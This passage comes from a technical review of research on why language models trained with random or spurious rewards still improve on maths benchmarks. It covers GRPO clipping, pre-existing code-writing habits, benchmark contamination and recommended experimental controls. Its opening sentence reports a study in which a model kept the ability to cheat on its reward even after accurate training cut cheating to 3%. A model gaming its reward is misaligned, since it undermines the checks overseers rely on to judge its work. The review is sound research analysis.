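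A model may still be able to use a shortcut that it now rarely takes. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which training with an accurate reward reduced cheating to 3%, but the model kept the ability to cheat.

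## Why can a language model improve when its rewards are coin flips?

The main studies roughly agree that coin-flip rewards can raise a language model's score if training happens to strengthen a useful habit the model already has. They disagree about what strengthens that habit, since rewards that don't depend on the model's answers don't, on average, push the model in any direction.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, using GRPO with 16 responses to each problem and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Between runs, they changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and the table shows its gains after 300 steps.

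| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| The model's most common answer, only on problems where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewards for wrong answers still carry some information, because many of those answers were close to the right ones and the model had to produce a readable answer to get a reward. Coin-flip rewards carry no information about the response. Even if most of the rewarded responses were correct, that wouldn't help the model, because GRPO compares responses within a group and most of the penalised ones would have been correct too.

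Biased coins also worked. Shao and colleagues tried reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, and after a period of fluctuation each run gained 15 to 20 points and kept the gain. With a probability of zero, nothing changed. The gain at 0.001 is especially odd because each step used 64 problems with 16 responses each, so only about one of the 1,024 responses earned a reward, and nearly all the groups of 16 had no effect.

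The gains from random reward depended heavily on the model and the test. A smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, improved later and by only 4.9 points on AMC, a set of competition problems. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random reward and 15.3 from correct reward. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, correct reward worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little with random rewards, or got worse.

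### A habit of writing code

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it couldn't run the code. Asked for the distance between two points, for example, it wrote a short program, made up the program's output to 15 decimal places, and then gave the correct answer, 3√13. About 61% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28% of those without. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code gradually rose to 95.6%.

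The shift to code can account for about half of the improvement. If accuracy had stayed at 61% for answers with code and 28% for answers without it, increasing the share of answers with code from 65% to 95.6% would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Shao and colleagues also found that, averaged over their different rewards, 58% of the gain came from problems where the model switched from ordinary language to code.

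Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with a sentence about using Python encouraged its habit of writing code and raised its score by 15 points, without any training. The same sentence cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. That model never wrote code unprompted, so random reward had no such habit to strengthen. One version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its answers but was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without it, so strengthening that habit would make it less accurate.

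Code is only part of the explanation. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was rewarded only for responses that matched a wrong answer and contained no Python, its MATH-500 score rose as much as when Python was allowed. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also made the model repeat itself less. Before training, adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise the model's score considerably, so its initial score of 49.4% understates what it could already do.

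### Does clipping favour existing habits?

Something still has to move the model towards code rather than away from it. Shao and colleagues proposed clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can usefully move before the model writes new responses. GRPO makes several updates with each batch of responses. In these runs, each update used 128 of the 1,024 responses, which makes eight updates per batch. After the first update, the model's probabilities differ from those it had when it wrote the responses, and GRPO tracks the ratio

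ratio = probability of the token now / probability when the model wrote it

With a limit of 20%, a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once the ratio of its new probability to its original one passes 1.2, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once the ratio falls below 0.8. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally, but past either limit only the pushes back towards the original probability take effect.

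The limits are not equally easy to reach, though they sound balanced. The table uses θ, the two-action learner's parameter, for one token that starts at a probability of 0.8 and another that starts at 0.01.

| Starting probability | Upper limit | Rise in θ needed | Lower limit | Fall in θ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.79 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.23 |

A random walk will usually take the likely token to its lower limit first, where clipping leaves only upward pushes, and will more often take the rare token to its upper limit first, where clipping leaves only downward ones. A token that starts with a probability above 0.833 can never reach its upper limit, because that limit is above 1. Clipping should therefore slowly favour whatever the model already tends to write.

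To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, and they changed the batch sizes in two ways so that each batch produced only one update. Over about 650 steps, none of these runs reproduced the steady rise in code use and accuracy. The average probability of the model's tokens rose with clipping and stayed about level without it. But when they repeated the unclipped training with different random seeds, the results varied widely, and some runs improved a lot by chance. In the first version of the paper, they called the clipping explanation a conjecture, but in the February 2026 revision they present the clipping bias as something they have shown.

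Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in December 2025 with the same model, training problems and main settings, and found nearly the reverse. Accuracy could decline with clipping and often improved without it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also proved that, with settings like these, the unclipped part of the update is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

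The proof compares only the sizes of the two parts, and the larger part has no consistent direction. Random steps partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the effect of a steady push grows in proportion to that number. If clipping added a steady push one-seventeenth the size of a typical random step, its total effect would match that of the random steps after about 17², or 289, updates. Shao and colleagues' 300 training steps contained about 2,400 updates. The real push is probably weaker, since the bound also counts corrections that cancel each other. Still, the bound can't rule out clipping as the explanation, and the conflicting runs are the better evidence against it.

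Chen and colleagues find that entropy consistently fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in either case. They conclude that clipping makes the model more decisive without giving it useful information about the answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated and hardly improved.

The two groups agree that clipping concentrates the model on fewer kinds of response, and that this helps only if those responses tend to be right. They disagree about whether clipping caused the gains. Chen and colleagues used a different default prompt, and this model is very sensitive to wording, which may explain part of the disagreement.

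### Do strong models have less to lose?

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on how often the model is already right. Suppose *n* of the 16 responses in a group are correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, accurate rewards would give the correct responses a total advantage of

n × (1 − n/16)

They define the damage as the amount by which coin flips fall short of this total. Its average is n(16 − n)/16, and its variance is a quarter of that.

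| Correct responses out of 16 | Average damage | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 0.44 |

This fits their observation that accuracy fluctuates less in models that are already right about 70% of the time than in models right half the time. They also prove that when most responses are correct, withholding rewards from correct responses causes more of the damage than rewarding wrong ones. They argue that strong models are therefore more likely to improve.

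However, the average damage is just as small for a model that is nearly always wrong. It also equals the entire advantage that accurate rewards would have given correct responses, so coin flips give those responses no advantage on average. The calculation can explain why a strong model suffers less from noise, but not why it improves.

The experiments are more persuasive than the formula. Chen and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model already trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, improved under random reward, unlike ordinary Llama models. In one run without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the updates grew out of control and accuracy collapsed. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no comparable gains. So the effect is not confined to Qwen models, and stronger models within a family seem to benefit more. But Chen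 and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama and the stronger reasoning model show signs of having seen MATH-500 during training, so this comparison cannot rule out memorisation.

### Had the model already seen the test?

MATH-500 was public before developers trained the Qwen2.5 models, so its questions may have been in the models' training data, a problem known as contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for this by giving models only the beginning of each question and letting them continue. One prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The full question is about how many such *n* make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Qwen2.5-7B completed it word for word and then answered it correctly.

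The table shows how often two models completed a question exactly, or still answered it correctly, after seeing only the first 60% of its text.

| Model and test | Exact completion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, newer LiveMathBench | 0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, newer LiveMathBench | 0% | 1.0% |

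This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen much of MATH-500. To test whether memory caused the gains, Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, using random numbers and operations. They trained on 700 problems of each length and tested on 300 others. Accurate rewards produced steady improvement, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable, with at most small gains on the five-step problems. Reversed rewards quickly destroyed performance.

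The new problems also differed in other ways, though. Their answers could have ten decimal places, which the model could almost never get exactly right. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for close answers in the accurate-reward runs, while the random rewards were still 0 or 1. There may also have been no better method for random reward to bring out, because the problems were long calculations. The result shows that random reward doesn't help with every mathematical task, but it doesn't prove that memorised answers caused the gains on MATH-500.

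Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower with its official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message, than without it. Much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to the score it could already reach without the template. They attribute the rest to memorisation combined with clipping. If the model already gives a memorised answer high probability, clipping should favour that answer further. This part of their explanation depends on the clipping mechanism that Chen and colleagues dispute.

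Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memory retrieval inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. During training on rewards for wrong answers, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the perplexity of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. This suggests Qwen got better at producing particular answers but worse at predicting language in general.

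They then copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and checked whether correct answers came back. Layers 18 to 20 seemed to trigger the answers, and later layers seemed to adapt to the change. Scaling certain neurons in this part of the network could strengthen or weaken the effect. Llama showed no similar pattern.

This is good evidence that retrieval contributes to the gains, but Yan and colleagues partly assumed that conclusion by treating questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, where they assume no leakage. The same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards, and they attribute this to better formatting or to abilities the model already had. Shao and colleagues also found evidence against pure recall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when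 they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, although it stopped using code when they changed the story around the numbers.

### The same coin flips for two models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from that of its training data by giving two models the same responses and rewards. Both were checkpoints (saved versions) of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The earlier one came from the end of pre-training, which uses mostly web text. The later one had seen five billion more tokens in mid-training, which uses more carefully chosen text. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses to synthetic school-level arithmetic problems, and both then learned from each set with the same coin-flip rewards.

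Every combination had 16 runs of 500 updates. The last column, calculated from the published averages, leaves out the best run.

| Wrote the responses | Learned from them | Accuracy before | Best final accuracy | Mean gain | Mean gain without the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
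| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 | 11.7 |

Both models learned from the same responses, with the same lucky rewards for wrong answers, so neither the responses nor the rewards can explain why their results differed. Mao and colleagues conclude that something in the starting model determines how it responds to training. The evidence for this is much stronger in the lower half of the table, because with the earlier checkpoint's responses, nearly all of the later checkpoint's average gain came from a single run that reached 80%.

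In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a checkpoint from later in mid-training on questions made of random tokens, along with an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and end with the answer on a marked line. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% throughout training. They report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

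So a model can sometimes improve without correct rewards or even real questions, as long as the prompt elicits the right kind of behaviour. Mao and colleagues generated the arithmetic problems themselves, so memorised test answers are unlikely to explain the improvement. They accept that the change could be superficial. The model may only become more reliable at laying out and finishing a calculation, without understanding arithmetic any better.

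They also followed OLMo-2 through its earlier training and describe three stages:

- In the *dormant* stage, after 34 billion tokens, neither kind of reward helped. Correct reward raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points and random reward by 0.5.
- In the *receptive* stage, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct reward raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average, and random reward by 4.3.
- In the *autodidactic*, or self-taught, stage, five billion tokens into mid-training, random reward raised it by 26.8 points.

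Despite the third stage's name, its results varied widely. Across twelve checkpoints from mid-training, the average effect of random reward ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the 26.8-point gain, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Another model, OLMo-3-7B, showed large gains from random reward only later in mid-training, and the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B never did. The timing of the stages also varied by task.

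### Lucky runs and average gains

The best of many runs can look impressive even if random reward does nothing on average. If random reward only scattered the final scores around the starting score, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 16 runs would typically show a gain of about 18 points.

Choosing that run also brings back the information that random reward was supposed to exclude. Mao and colleagues prove that coin flips contain no information about which responses are correct, so training would go exactly the same with a different answer key. But this holds only if nobody uses the answer key to decide when to stop or which run to keep, and a researcher who picks the highest-scoring run has used it. The mean gain over all runs avoids this problem, and Mao and colleagues use it in their own definition.

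Random updates can raise a model's average accuracy without consistently favouring the right answer, because a model with a low score has more room to rise than to fall. The two-action learner with θ at −2 gives the right answer 12% of the time. If random updates move θ up or down by 2 with equal probability, its accuracy becomes either 50% or 2%, an average of 26%. The same updates would lower the accuracy of a learner that starts at 88% to an average of 74%.

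This may be part of what happened at the checkpoint with the largest gain. Four of its eight runs finished between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four must have finished close to where they started, on average. This explanation cannot be complete, because another checkpoint lost 11.8 points on average.

This explanation also doesn't fit Qwen2.5-Math-7B well, because that model started near 50%, where rises and falls should roughly cancel. However, it already wrote code about 65% of the time. A random walk in θ that starts at 65% reaches 95% before 5% about six times in ten. All four of Shao and colleagues' reward probabilities led to improvement, and four such walks would all reach 95% first about 13% of the time. That hints at a real push towards code but is far from proof, and the calculation treats a large network as if it had one parameter.

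### Random reward as a control and as a probe

Gupta and Joshi reviewed the dispute in October 2026 and consider it unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also partly compatible. Clipping might strengthen behaviours the starting model already has, including recall of memorised answers, and the model would determine which other behaviours could be strengthened. No study has yet varied all of these factors together.

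For anyone testing a new training method, the more immediate problem is that a rise in accuracy may have nothing to do with the reward. The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including runs with spurious rewards as controls and testing several families of model. Taken together, the experiments call for a longer list:

| Control | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| The same training with coin-flip rewards | Gains that do not depend on correct answers |
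| A reward for layout alone | Gains from better formatting |
| Better prompts without training | An artificially low starting score |
| A test newer than the model's training data | Memorised questions |
| Another family of models | Habits peculiar to one family |
| One update per batch | Effects of clipping |

The coin-flip run gives the most direct comparison for judging how much a model learns from correct rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only 7.7 points higher on MATH-500 with correct rewards than with random ones. If a model gained nothing from random rewards, its whole improvement with correct rewards would count as learning from them. The control also matters for experiments on noisy rewards. If a model improves by 21 points when its rewards carry no information, a good score with 40% of rewards reversed is weak evidence that it learned from the remaining 60%. But the control needs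 the same algorithm and model as the main experiment. When Lv and colleagues reversed half of the rewards for a general-purpose Qwen model trained with PPO, its performance collapsed.

Mao and colleagues also want to use random reward as a probe, to find abilities that a model has but rarely shows. The usual method trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity, with the correct answers as labels, so the classifier may learn the task from those labels instead of detecting what the model can already do. Random reward avoids this problem because it carries no information about the correct answers. Ordinary tests can miss differences in hidden ability between models. Two OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5% on arithmetic, but after training with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

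Training on random rewards can show that an ability was within a model's reach, but a failed run doesn't show that the ability was absent, because a different prompt or sequence of coin flips might have brought it out. The test also takes many runs. At the checkpoint where half the runs improved greatly and half barely improved, the average gain over eight runs was 26.8 points, with a standard error of about 10 points. Halving that error would take about 32 runs.
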